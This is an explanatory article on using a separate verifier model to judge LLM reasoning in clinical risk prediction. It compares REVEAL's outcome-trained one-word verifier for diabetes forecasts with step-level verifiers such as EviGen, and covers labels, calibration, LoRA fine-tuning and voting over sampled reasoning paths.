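# Using a separate verifier model to judge whether an LLM's clinical risk reasoning is correct

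## Predicting a patient's risk from clinical notes, and checking the prediction with a second model

Clinical risk prediction means using a patient's current record to estimate whether they will develop a disease later. Much of that record is free-text notes that doctors and nurses write at each visit. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given. It can read the notes, predict an outcome and explain its reasons. A model in this role is called the reasoner. Some systems add a verifier, a separate model that reads the same notes and the reasoner's prediction and explanation, then judges whether the analysis is correct.

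*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, REVEAL, for type 2 diabetes. In one example, the reasoner received the notes from a woman's last two visits and was asked to assess, from concrete medical evidence, whether she was likely to be diagnosed in the near future. It answered "true", citing a body mass index of 33.4, high at both visits, and a mother with type 2 diabetes. The verifier must read the two notes and that analysis, then reply with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect".

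The right reply is not obvious. A senior endocrinologist who read the same notes also rated her risk as high, because of her obesity and family history. But the explanation wrongly puts a BMI of 33.4 in Class 2 obesity, which starts at 35. The hospital's data also list her among the patients without diabetes, so by the recorded outcome the prediction was wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that the record may be wrong, because the disease may have developed late or outside the period that the data cover.

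### Why a forecast is harder to check than an exam answer

Nobody can tell whether a forecast is correct when the reasoner makes it, because the answer depends on events that have not happened yet. Even the eventual outcome is a weak test of any single forecast. Suppose a doctor correctly puts a patient's risk of a disease at 70 percent. Three in ten such patients will stay free of the disease, and for each of them "high risk" will count as an error, though no better reading of the notes was possible. A careless argument, meanwhile, will count as correct whenever the patient's outcome happens to match the prediction.

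The notes also make prediction harder. Chaturvedi and colleagues used the private records of a US hospital and MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston medical center. The private records average about three notes per patient and about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per note. MIMIC-IV covers intensive care only, 84.5 percent of its patient records consist of a single visit, and its curators blank out dates for privacy, which removes much of the timeline. The team tried giving the reasoner between one and ten notes per patient and got the best results with the last two, so both models judge a patient's future from a small part of their history. Neither model can account for a blood test at another clinic or a change of diet that nobody wrote down.

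Even the recorded outcome is uncertain. Onset is usually dated by the first diabetes code in the hospital's structured data, which often appears later than the diagnosis in the notes. When Chaturvedi and colleagues had an LLM search the notes for an explicit diagnosis, the two dates differed for 585 of 2,302 diabetic patients in the private collection (25 percent) and 2,298 of 5,207 in MIMIC-IV (44 percent). They corrected the dates and dropped every note from the diagnosis onward so that the reasoner had to predict diabetes and couldn't simply find it in the notes. But they searched only the notes of patients who had a diabetes code, so anyone whose diagnosis was noted but never coded would still count as healthy.

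### Verifiers with an answer key and verifiers without one

Researchers use "verifier" for two different tools. A reference-based verifier compares an answer with a known correct one, while a reference-free verifier must judge the answer without one, using the question itself, which here means the clinical notes.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, used a reference-based verifier to train a medical model. They started from 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions, removed the easy and ambiguous ones, and rewrote the rest as 40,000 open questions with one correct answer each. In the first stage, GPT-4o wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer to each question. Under a separate prompt, GPT-4o also acted as the verifier, comparing the answer with the key and returning True or False. They used an LLM for this because medicine has too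 many synonyms for exact text matching. When the verdict was False, GPT-4o tried another line of reasoning, and the medical model then trained on the attempts that were judged True. In the second stage, the medical model wrote its own reasoning and answers, and received a reward of 1 for an answer judged True and 0.1 for one judged False. Together, the two stages raised the average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter model by 8.5 points.

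This verifier sees only the answer and the key, not the chain of reasoning. It could not check a prediction for the woman with the BMI of 33.4, or for any other new patient, because there is no known outcome to compare it with. Only a reference-free verifier, which judges predictions without a key, can be used for these patients. Its developers may still use the known outcomes of past patients as training labels, as long as the verifier does not see the outcome of the patient it is judging.

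### How verifiers came out of mathematics

Verifiers that work without an answer key grew out of research on school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed that a language model rarely recovers from a mistake in a solution, so they trained a verifier to choose among many solutions. They had a model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, marked each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained the verifier to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the verifier scored 100 new solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered on its own.

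Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which is encouraging for a hospital with little computing power. But they took this as a hint that the verifier often relies on coarse heuristics instead of checking solutions thoroughly. Sampling more solutions helped only up to about 400, after which the search began to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

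This experiment uses outcome labels, which mark a solution as correct if its final answer is correct. In risk prediction, an outcome label records whether the prediction matched what later happened to the patient. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning and are still labeled correct. In one of their printed samples, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with a right answer and a faulty explanation, which counts as a verifier error under the outcome label. The problem is worse when the answer is yes or no, because a reasoner can get it right by chance.

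Sampling can also help without a verifier. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 reasoning paths per problem, each with its own explanation and answer, and took the majority answer. This method, called self-consistency, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on the school math problems that Cobbe's team had published. It assumes that correct reasoning paths tend to reach the same answer while mistaken ones reach different answers. That is plausible for a math problem with thousands of possible wrong answers. But a yes-or-no forecast of diabetes has only one wrong answer, so all the mistaken paths agree. If the model is wrong about a patient more often than not, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single sample.

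Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a verifier on step labels, each of which marks one step of the reasoning as sound and supported, or not. They collected 800,000 of these labels from human readers, covering 75,000 solutions up to the first wrong step in each. The verifier scores a whole solution by multiplying the step probabilities, so ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60. On recent science and mathematics exams, where each method had 100 solutions to choose from, the step-trained verifier reached 72.9 percent accuracy, compared with 63.8 percent for a verifier trained on outcome labels and 61.3 percent for majority voting. The two verifiers had different training sets, so the labels may not explain the whole difference between them, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where only the labels differed.

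*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied the strategy of spending more computation when a model answers and less on building a larger model. On competition mathematics, this let a model beat one about 14 times its size on problems where the smaller model already had some success, but it helped very little on the hardest problems. Snell and colleagues expected the benefit to be greatest when a model has the knowledge it needs and only has to draw inferences. Clinical notes often don't meet that condition, because sampling more answers can't recover a test result that is missing from the notes. They also found that a verifier trained on the labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* was easy to fool when it scored a different model's output, probably because that output differed from the solutions in its training data. A hospital that adopts a newer reasoning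 model but keeps its old verifier should expect the same problem.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that uses verifiers to check mathematical proofs without a reference solution. It scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold cutoff. The verifiers were not fully reliable, as they gave too much credit to two proofs that received one point each from the official graders.

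### Measuring the predictions: 100 patients

A small example with invented figures helps explain the measures that researchers use for these systems. Of 100 patients, 12 develop diabetes, and the system labels 31 of the 100 as high risk. The 12 percent rate is close to the share of people in the US who have the disease, 11.6 percent.

| | Develop diabetes | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 9 | 22 | 31 |
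| Labeled low risk | 3 | 66 | 69 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Recall is the share of a group that the system labels correctly. It is 75 percent both for the patients who develop diabetes (9 of 12) and for those who don't (66 of 88). Precision is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, which is 9 of 31, or 29 percent. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a system that labeled everyone low-risk would be right about 88 patients but would find none of the 12 who develop diabetes.

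Precision depends heavily on how common the disease is in the test group. If half the patients went on to develop diabetes, the same system, with the same recall in both groups, would have a precision of 75 percent. Chaturvedi and colleagues built the REVEAL test sets with about equal numbers of patients with and without diabetes. They warn that this may inflate their precision figures, and they emphasize recall and AUC.

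AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a random patient who develops the disease gets a higher risk score than a random patient who does not. Random guessing gives 50 percent. The table contains 12 × 88 = 1,056 such pairs. If the system gives only the two labels, it ranks 594 pairs correctly (9 × 66), ranks 66 incorrectly (3 × 22) and ties on the other 396. Ties count half, so the AUC is 792 of 1,056, or 75 percent. A system that gives each patient a finer score can break those ties, which may raise or lower the AUC.

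Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose the system had told each of the 31 high-risk patients that their risk was 60 percent. Only 29 percent of them develop diabetes, so the stated risk would be about twice the observed rate, which would matter a good deal to a patient deciding whether to start treatment. Recall and AUC would not show this error, because they depend on how patients are ranked and where the cutoff is set.

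For a verifier, the number to calibrate is the verifier score, the probability between 0 and 1 that it gives to "correct". Of all reasoning paths with a score of 0.8, 80 percent should be correct. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, set out what this buys when a system combines a verifier with voting. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reasoner produces path $y$ from input $x$, let $V(y \mid x)$ be the verifier score, and let $c = 1$ mean that the path is correct. With a calibrated verifier,

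$$P(y \mid x)\,V(y \mid x) = \Pr(y,\, c = 1 \mid x).$$

Weighting each sampled path by its score therefore estimates which answer is most common among the correct paths. For example, six of a patient's ten paths might predict diabetes, each with a score of 0.3, while the other four predict no diabetes, each with a score of 0.7. A simple majority vote predicts diabetes by six to four, but the weighted vote predicts no diabetes by 2.8 to 1.8. This correction depends on the quality of the scores, and Fadeeva and colleagues caution that trained verifiers can be miscalibrated and can transfer poorly between domains.

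### Four competing designs

REVEAL uses a small verifier that learns from patients' outcomes and gives each analysis a one-word verdict. A step-by-step verifier instead checks each claim in the explanation separately against the record. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) built one for notes that an LLM drafts from conversations between doctors and patients, described in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*. An evidence-seeking verifier looks up medical sources before it decides, and gives written reasons for its verdict. Direct prediction uses no verifier and often no explanation, and trains a single model to predict risk from the notes.

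## The case for a small verifier trained on patient outcomes

A verifier learns from labeled examples, and in medicine the labels are usually the hardest part to get. Step labels require a clinician to read each explanation and mark where it goes wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues considered expert-written reasoning too costly to collect in bulk, especially from clinicians who are already overworked. Outcome labels take far less work, because a hospital with several years of records already has data on which past patients developed diabetes. A short program can label thousands of predictions correct or incorrect by comparing them with those outcomes.

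REVEAL's verifier learns from these labels. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe REVEAL as a lightweight test-time framework that distills an LLM's reasoning into a smaller verifier model. "Test-time" means that the system does extra work when it makes a prediction, by sampling several reasoning paths and choosing among them. They use "distills" loosely. In ordinary distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large model's output, whereas this verifier learns to predict whether the large model's output matches what happened to the patient.

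The reasoner is Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior). The team used it without further training. The verifier started as Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.24 billion weights and dates from September 25, 2024, according to the model page for NVIDIA's *Llama-3.2-1B*. The team fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on their own examples.

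Anyone can download both models, so a hospital can run them on its own hardware without sending notes to an outside company. Privacy was one of the constraints Chaturvedi and colleagues set out to meet. They accessed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 through other companies' servers and tested them only on MIMIC-IV, not on the private hospital's notes.

The design also assumes that a model can judge an analysis more easily than it can write a good one. Without that advantage, a verifier with less than a sixth of the reasoner's weights would be unlikely to work. Cobbe and colleagues made the same assumption about mathematics. *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) offers some medical evidence for it from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text. In that study, the verifier's verdicts were often more than 70 percent accurate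 even on tasks where the answering model was right less than half the time.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a verifier that rejects every answer will be 70 percent accurate if the model is right only 30 percent of the time. The task is also easier to check than a forecast, because the text given to the verifier is enough to determine whether a statement follows from it.

### Which patients and notes the models see

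The private collection began with about 3.7 million notes from 164,910 patients, 15,140 of whom had a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. Chaturvedi and colleagues first discarded every note written after a cutoff three days before the coded diagnosis, to allow for the delay between a clinician's note and the hospital's code. Only 4,138 of the diabetic patients had any notes left. The other 73 percent had no usable history at this hospital before their diagnosis, so the system learns only from people who were already coming in for some other reason.

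Further filters removed small demographic groups, including Asian patients in the private collection, and notes shorter than 100 words. A senior endocrinologist helped choose which types of notes and authors to keep. That left 2,302 diabetic patients, and correcting diagnosis dates reduced the number to 1,717. To search the notes for earlier diagnoses, the team used Llama 3.1 8B, which is also the reasoner. They gave it two differently worded prompts and relied on cases where it answered yes to both, after a manual check of 50 samples showed that this was more accurate.

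The team processed MIMIC-IV in a similar way. Its notes are discharge summaries, and the team kept only the chief complaint, the history of the present illness and the discharge instructions. Of 14,101 patients with type 2 diabetes, 5,952 had notes from before the diagnosis, and 2,909 remained at the end. For this public collection, the team also corrected the dates using GPT-4o and manual cleaning.

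Chaturvedi and colleagues then fitted a simple statistical model that estimated each person's chance of having diabetes from demographics alone, and matched each diabetic patient with the unused non-diabetic patient whose estimate was closest. They did this for the private test set and for the whole MIMIC-IV collection. Before matching, the demographic model had an AUC of 73.4 percent in the private collection and 63.6 percent in MIMIC-IV, so a system could have looked quite competent by using little more than age, a shortcut that matching mostly removes.

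Both REVEAL models still receive the demographics. The prompt opens with the patient's age, race and gender, followed by the last two notes and their dates. For the private collection, the opening also includes ethnicity where the hospital recorded it. Including the demographics made the language models slightly more accurate. The reasoner's instructions include a warning not to rely on age alone.

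The limit of two notes gave the best predictions. Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute the poorer results with more notes to the notes' length and detail. The models had room for more, since Llama 3.2 1B accepts up to 131,072 tokens, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face, and ten notes of average length from the private hospital come to about 12,000. With only two notes, both models may be unable to detect a slow rise in blood sugar over several years.

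### How outcomes become training labels

For each training patient, the team had the reasoner produce five reasoning paths. A language model can choose each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns, so five runs on the same notes can produce different explanations and predictions. The team then gave each path an outcome label.

Suppose that three of the five reasoning paths for a patient predict diabetes and two do not. If the record later shows a diagnosis, the three are labeled "correct" and the two "incorrect". The errors are natural rather than invented, and they come from the same reasoner that the verifier will judge in use.

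The team kept only patients whose five paths included both predictions. They say this gives each remaining case both valid and invalid reasoning, so the verifier can learn what separates the two. This left 5,550 training examples from the private collection (1,110 patients at five paths each) and 9,180 from MIMIC-IV (1,836 patients). They trained a separate verifier on each dataset.

The filter favors patients about whom the reasoner is unsure. If the reasoner predicts diabetes for a given patient with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that five runs disagree is

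$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5.$$

This is 94 percent when $p$ is 0.5, 41 percent when it is 0.9 and 10 percent when it is 0.98. The training data therefore excludes most patients for whom the reasoner nearly always gives the same answer, including those for whom that answer is nearly always wrong. As a result, the verifier trains on few of the reasoner's most confident mistakes.

The filter ensures that the same notes appear with both labels, so the verifier can't work out the label from the notes alone. It also can't approve every prediction of diabetes, unless those predictions are right nearly every time. But it could still judge a prediction without reading the explanation. It could estimate from the notes whether the patient will develop diabetes, then answer "correct" if its estimate matches the one word that states the reasoner's prediction.

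The labels do little to discourage this, because two reasoning paths that make the same prediction for the same patient always get the same label, regardless of their explanations. The verifier can learn to prefer careful explanations only from differences between patients, and only if such explanations accompany correct predictions more often across the training set.

Giving the verifier the explanation could still help, even though the explanation contains only patient information already in the notes if the reasoner made nothing up. A small model may miss what matters in 2,400 tokens of clinical text, and an explanation that picks out the obesity, the mother's diabetes and the last blood sugar result could help it find those facts. The verifier may benefit from this without checking whether the argument is coherent.

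The outcome label also has no time limit. The reasoner's prompt is about a diagnosis "in the near future", and the verifier's prompt uses the word "imminent". Yet the team counted a patient as diabetic no matter when the diagnosis came, and in MIMIC-IV it could come up to four and a half years after the last note. An analysis that found no sign of imminent diabetes in a patient diagnosed years later might have been right about the near future, but it would have been labeled "incorrect".

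### Training 0.07 percent of the weights

Memory determined the size of the verifier. Chaturvedi and colleagues could not fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory because the processor ran out of memory even when training on one example at a time. The 1-billion-weight model fit, and they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to reduce the resources needed to fine-tune it.

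In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) addressed the memory demands of ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in a model. During training, the computer must store each weight and the direction in which to change it, and the usual training algorithm also keeps running averages of past changes. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this took 1.2 terabytes of memory. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task requires only a simple change to its weights, which a much smaller set of numbers can express.

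Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers that transform one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be, because every row of the correction is a mixture of the same $r$ rows. With a rank of 1, for example, every row is a multiple of the same single row. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. Training begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the correction is zero at first and the model behaves exactly as it did before.

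Hu and colleagues used this method to cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. On the language tasks they tried, it performed as well as full fine-tuning or better, and a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices with 12,288 rows. After training, an engineer can merge the correction into the original weights, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original. *BaLoRA* (2026) extends the method with a Bayesian version.

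Chaturvedi and colleagues used a rank of 8 and an $\alpha$ of 16, so the model doubles the product $BA$ before adding it. They applied LoRA to the query and value matrices in each layer. Both belong to the attention mechanism, through which a model draws on earlier words as it processes the current one. Roughly, the query matrix affects which earlier words the model draws on, and the value matrix affects what information it takes from them.

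The dimensions in the Hugging Face file make it possible to count the trained weights:

| Matrix | Size | Original weights | LoRA weights at rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, one layer | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,194,304 | 32,768 |
| Value, one layer | 2,048 × 512 | 1,048,576 | 20,480 |
| Both, all 16 layers | | 83,886,080 | 851,968 |

The total agrees with the figure of about 850,000 that Chaturvedi and colleagues give, which is 0.07 percent of the model's 1.24 billion weights.

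Training with LoRA still requires enough memory to hold the whole frozen model and the intermediate results for every token of the notes, because training uses both to compute the updates to $A$ and $B$. With long clinical notes, the intermediate results take up a lot of memory. Even with the small verifier, the team could process only one example at a time, and they combined the results of two examples before each weight update.

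The small verifier was trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the training examples, which comes to about 79,000 small adjustments for the private collection. Cobbe and colleagues trained their mathematics verifiers on about 750,000 solutions, with only one pass. They also found that verifiers gave no benefit when the training set was small, and suspected that the model was memorizing correct answers before it could learn what correct reasoning looks like. A verifier trained on 1,110 patients for 30 passes could similarly memorize which of them developed diabetes.

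To guard against this, Chaturvedi and colleagues used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the model can't depend too heavily on any one part. In the mathematics experiments, dropout had substantially reduced memorization in verifiers that, like REVEAL's, give one score to a whole solution. The small number of trainable weights probably also helps. The team also set aside 5 percent of the examples for validation, tested the verifier on them after every epoch, and kept the version that did best.

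The validation set may not be fully independent of the training set. The team chose it at random, keeping the proportions of "correct" and "incorrect" labels the same. If the team sampled individual paths, a patient with one path in the validation set would usually have the other four in the training set. A verifier that had memorized the patient's outcome from those four could use it to label the fifth. This could inflate the validation accuracy, which reached 84.9 percent for the private collection and 67.5 percent for MIMIC-IV. Keeping all of a patient's paths in the same set would avoid the problem.

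### Why the verdict is one word

The verifier receives the same demographics and notes as the reasoner, followed by the reasoner's full output under the heading "Analysis". It must label the analysis correct or incorrect, and its instructions end with "No explanation is needed. Only output one of the two labels above."

The system turns this reply into a verifier score by looking at the probabilities behind it. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which for Llama 3.2 1B means 128,256 of them. REVEAL takes the probabilities of the two permitted answers and divides the first by their sum:

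$$s = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + P(\text{incorrect})}.$$

If the model gives 0.45 to "correct", 0.15 to "incorrect" and the remaining 0.40 to everything else, the score is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75. The division makes paths comparable when the model puts different amounts of probability on irrelevant words. It can also hide an almost complete failure to follow the instructions. A model that gave 0.03 to "correct" and 0.01 to "incorrect" would also score 0.75, despite putting 0.96 on everything else.

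Fine-tuning largely stops the verifier from answering with anything other than the two permitted words. Training penalizes the verifier according to how little probability it gave to the right label, so probability on irrelevant words is penalized as much as probability on the wrong label. On the private collection's validation examples, the share of answers outside the two permitted words fell from 1 percent before training to zero afterwards. A hospital's software can therefore use the verdict directly, without interpreting free text.

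The most obvious reason the verifier gives no explanation is that it was trained on outcome labels. Each label is a single bit, which can teach a model to output "correct" or "incorrect" but not to explain why. To train the verifier to write critiques, the team would have needed examples of good critiques, an expense that outcome labels avoid. The lack of such written examples also helps explain why they left the reasoner untuned. When they fine-tuned the 1-billion-weight model to predict diabetes directly, they had only outcomes to train it on, and it gave predictions without explanations. In REVEAL, the 8-billion-weight model keeps its ability to explain its reasoning because the outcome labels are used to train a second model, which doesn't need that ability.

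Another advantage, inferred from the design, is that a one-word verdict gives a score in a single step. The two answers begin with different tokens, so the system can read both probabilities at the first position of the reply. If the verifier wrote out its reasons first, its verdict would depend on whichever reasons it happened to write. For each of a patient's ten paths, the system would then have to sample several critiques and average their verdicts to get a stable score.

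The drawback is that the verifier can't write out its reasoning before it answers. Writing out the steps helps a model considerably when it has to solve a problem. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answers to math problems, its accuracy fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent. Judging a finished solution may take less reasoning, and their verifiers also gave scores without writing anything. But some checks on a clinical explanation take several steps. To notice that a BMI of 33.4 is not Class 2 obesity, the verifier must find the number in the analysis, recall where Class 2 begins and compare the two, all within the 16 layers of a single pass.

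### Choosing a prediction from ten paths

For a new patient, REVEAL samples ten reasoning paths, twice as many as in training, and the verifier scores each one. The system then takes the majority prediction among the $k$ highest-scoring paths. If $k$ is 10, the scores have no effect and the method is ordinary self-consistency. If $k$ is 1, the system uses the prediction from the highest-scoring path.

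The following example uses invented scores for one patient. Six of the ten paths predict diabetes and four do not. Each row shows the vote if the system keeps that path and all those above it.

| $k$ | Score of the last path kept | Its prediction | Votes for diabetes | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | No diabetes | 0 | 1 | No diabetes |
| 2 | 0.84 | Diabetes | 1 | 1 | Tie |
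| 3 | 0.80 | Diabetes | 2 | 1 | Diabetes |
| 4 | 0.77 | No diabetes | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 5 | 0.74 | No diabetes | 2 | 3 | No diabetes |
| 6 | 0.40 | Diabetes | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 7 | 0.35 | Diabetes | 4 | 3 | Diabetes |
| 8 | 0.30 | No diabetes | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 9 | 0.15 | Diabetes | 5 | 4 | Diabetes |
| 10 | 0.10 | Diabetes | 6 | 4 | Diabetes |

The prediction changes three times as $k$ goes through the odd numbers from 1 to 9, and an even $k$ needs a rule for ties. The vote also gives every selected path equal weight, so at $k = 7$ the path with a score of 0.35 counts as much as the one with 0.91. Weighting all ten votes by their scores, as Fadeeva and colleagues propose, would give 2.72 for no diabetes and 2.64 for diabetes, reversing the simple majority.

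These invented scores contradict each other, and a real system should check for this. The highest-scored path predicts no diabetes and scores 0.91, while the next predicts diabetes and scores 0.84. Exactly one of those predictions is correct under outcome labels, so the two probabilities should add up to about 1, but they add up to 1.75. When a verifier produces scores like these, the wording of the explanations must be affecting the scores in ways unrelated to the patient's actual risk.

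A consistent verifier might put another patient's chance of diabetes at 70 percent. It would then give about 0.7 to every path that predicts diabetes and about 0.3 to every path that doesn't. If only three of the ten paths predict diabetes, those three still rank highest. With $k$ at 1, 3 or 5, the system therefore predicts diabetes, despite the seven-to-three majority against it. At $k = 7$, the majority wins by four votes to three.

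More generally, for an odd $k$, the verifier can overturn the reasoner's majority only if at least $(k+1)/2$ paths support the other prediction. A small $k$ therefore gives more power to the verifier and a large one gives more to the reasoner. Suppose the reasoner gets a difficult patient right on only one run in five. Even a perfect verifier needs enough correct paths to choose from:

| $k$ | Correct paths needed among ten | Chance of having them |
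|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 2 | 62% |
| 5 | 3 | 32% |

The calculation seems to favor $k = 1$ only because it assumes a perfect verifier. With a real one, a single wrong path that scored highest would decide the prediction, and a vote among several paths gives some protection against that. In the mathematics experiments, Cobbe and colleagues got the best results by letting the top three to five of 100 solutions vote, and about the top 30 of 3,200. Those numbers don't carry over easily to ten paths and a yes-or-no question. A hospital would have to choose $k$ by trying several values on past patients excluded from both training and testing.

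No value of $k$ helps when all ten paths agree, because the verifier can't supply a prediction that the reasoner never made. If the reasoner has a 5 percent chance of giving the right prediction on each run, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the ten paths will contain it. The verifier's scores could still be informative when the paths agree, since ten scores near 0.1 would mean that it rejects the shared prediction. But REVEAL's vote uses only the order of the scores, so the system would return that prediction anyway.

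## The case for checking each reasoning step against the record

Most of the claims that support a forecast are about the present, so a reader can check them against the notes before the outcome is known. In the REVEAL example, no one knows yet whether the woman will develop diabetes, but a reader can check whether the notes mention her mother's diabetes and can see that a BMI of 33.4 is not Class 2 obesity. A step verifier scores such claims one at a time, so a low score points to a particular sentence.

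A doctor can't tell from a single low score for the whole analysis whether the reasoner misread a blood test, invented one, or drew a weak conclusion from a real one. A high score can be misleading too, because a right answer can rest on a false claim. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a medical exam question. Step 5 of the reasoning invents a result for AFP, a protein that some tumors release into the blood. Steps 8 and 9 rely on that result, but the reasoning still reaches the correct diagnosis, immature teratoma. A label based only on the final diagnosis would mark all of the reasoning "correct", and a doctor who trusted it would believe the patient had already had an AFP test.

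### How EviGen ties each claim to a note

*EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes explanations that software can check, and applies it to three forecasts: death within a year of leaving the hospital, and later diagnoses of autism and of ADHD in young children. A separate model, trained on outcomes, estimates the risk and selects the passages that contributed most to the estimate. An LLM then writes an explanation around those passages. EviGen's verifier marks doubtful steps in the explanation but does not influence the prediction, so its role is narrower than that of REVEAL's verifier.

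The explanation lists several factors, each with four parts: a summary, a word-for-word quote with the ID of the note it came from, brief reasoning, and an attribution score. The score is a positive or negative number showing how much the quoted passage raised or lowered the estimated risk. A closing section combines the factors.

Ordinary string matching checks the quotes. The software slides the quote $q$ along the cited note and compares it with each stretch of text $w$ of the same length:

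$$\text{score} = 100 \times \max_{w} \frac{\text{LCS}(q, w)}{|q|}.$$

Here LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other characters in between, and $|q|$ is the length of the quote. A score of 90 or more passes, so a quote can pass despite stray punctuation or spacing, but also despite a wrong number. One quote in a published example reads "Creatinine on admission was 3.8 from baseline 2.5-3.3." (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.) If the LLM had written 8.8 instead of 3.8, 53 of the quote's 54 characters would still match, and it would pass with a score of 98. An exact quote can also mislead, since "family history of diabetes" matches a note that reads "no family history of diabetes".

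String matching also can't show whether the reasoning follows from the quote. In the same example, EviGen attributes part of a heart-failure patient's risk to "declining exercise tolerance" and cites a real passage, but the passage only describes the patient's cardiac follow-up and a weight that varied between 153 and 162 pounds. The trained verifier, which is meant to catch this kind of error, flagged the step as a possible hallucination, meaning a claim with no basis in the evidence, and passed the other 26 steps. The final recommendations repeat the unsupported symptom without a flag.

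### Training on inserted errors

The verifier is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the model that was too large for Chaturvedi and colleagues to fine-tune. Li and colleagues had four processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each. They also compressed the frozen weights to 4 bits each, trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter, and limited each example to 2,048 tokens.

The patient records average about 15,000 tokens for the mortality forecast and more than 100,000 for the childhood forecasts, so the verifier reads only the selected evidence and the explanation. It can catch a claim that the evidence doesn't support, but it can't detect when the explanation omits an important fact from elsewhere in the record. It may also flag a true statement because the supporting note wasn't selected.

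For training examples, Li and colleagues took explanations written by EviGen's LLM and labeled every step as correct. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 30 corrupted versions of each explanation, altering three to seven randomly chosen steps. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Error type | What GPT-4o-mini did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Added a clinical claim absent from the evidence | "The patient has started dialysis" |
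| Factual inaccuracy | Changed a number, date or other detail | Creatinine of 3.8 becomes 2.8 |
| Unhelpfulness | Replaced a specific claim with a vague one | "Some kidney results were of concern" |
| Attribution distortion | Changed the sign or size of an attribution score | +0.12 becomes −0.12 |
| Provenance break | Credited a quote to the wrong document | The ID now belongs to an older note |

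Nobody has to read the explanations to label constructed errors, because the program that requests each error already has its type and location. The team paraphrased 40 percent of the sound steps so that the verifier couldn't treat altered wording as a sign of error. They also deleted one or two sound steps from a quarter of the corrupted versions to teach the verifier to detect missing content. The training set had 167,400 examples, from 1,800 patients with three explanations each and 31 versions of each explanation (the original and 30 corrupted ones).

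The original explanations were probably not all sound, though. In a separate test of EviGen's explanations for the mortality forecast, between 52.5 and 64.6 percent passed all 22 checks on their quotes and reasoning, depending on which LLM wrote them. A single bad quote fails an explanation, so most individual steps may be fine. But if the training explanations were similar, the training set labels some natural errors "correct", and these are the kind of errors the verifier needs to detect in use.

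### From raw probabilities to step scores

After each step, the verifier assigns probabilities to seven labels: "correct", the five error types, and a general error label that the team used for whole sections. The raw probabilities were badly skewed toward the general label, which received about half of the total, while "correct" received very little even when the step was sound.

Li and colleagues corrected this with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw probabilities to observed frequencies. If $p$ is the raw probability of "correct", the calibrated one is

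$$\hat{p} = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\sigma$ is the inverse of the logit and turns any number back into a probability. The team fitted $a$ and $b$ on 200 patients whom they had kept out of training, and got about 1.65 and 10.41. With these values, a raw probability of only 0.0018 becomes 0.5. The median sound step has a calibrated score of 0.963, which corresponds to a raw probability of about 0.013. The median corrupted step has a score of 0.375, or about 0.0013 before scaling. The verifier was already separating the two groups by a factor of ten, but at the very bottom of the scale.

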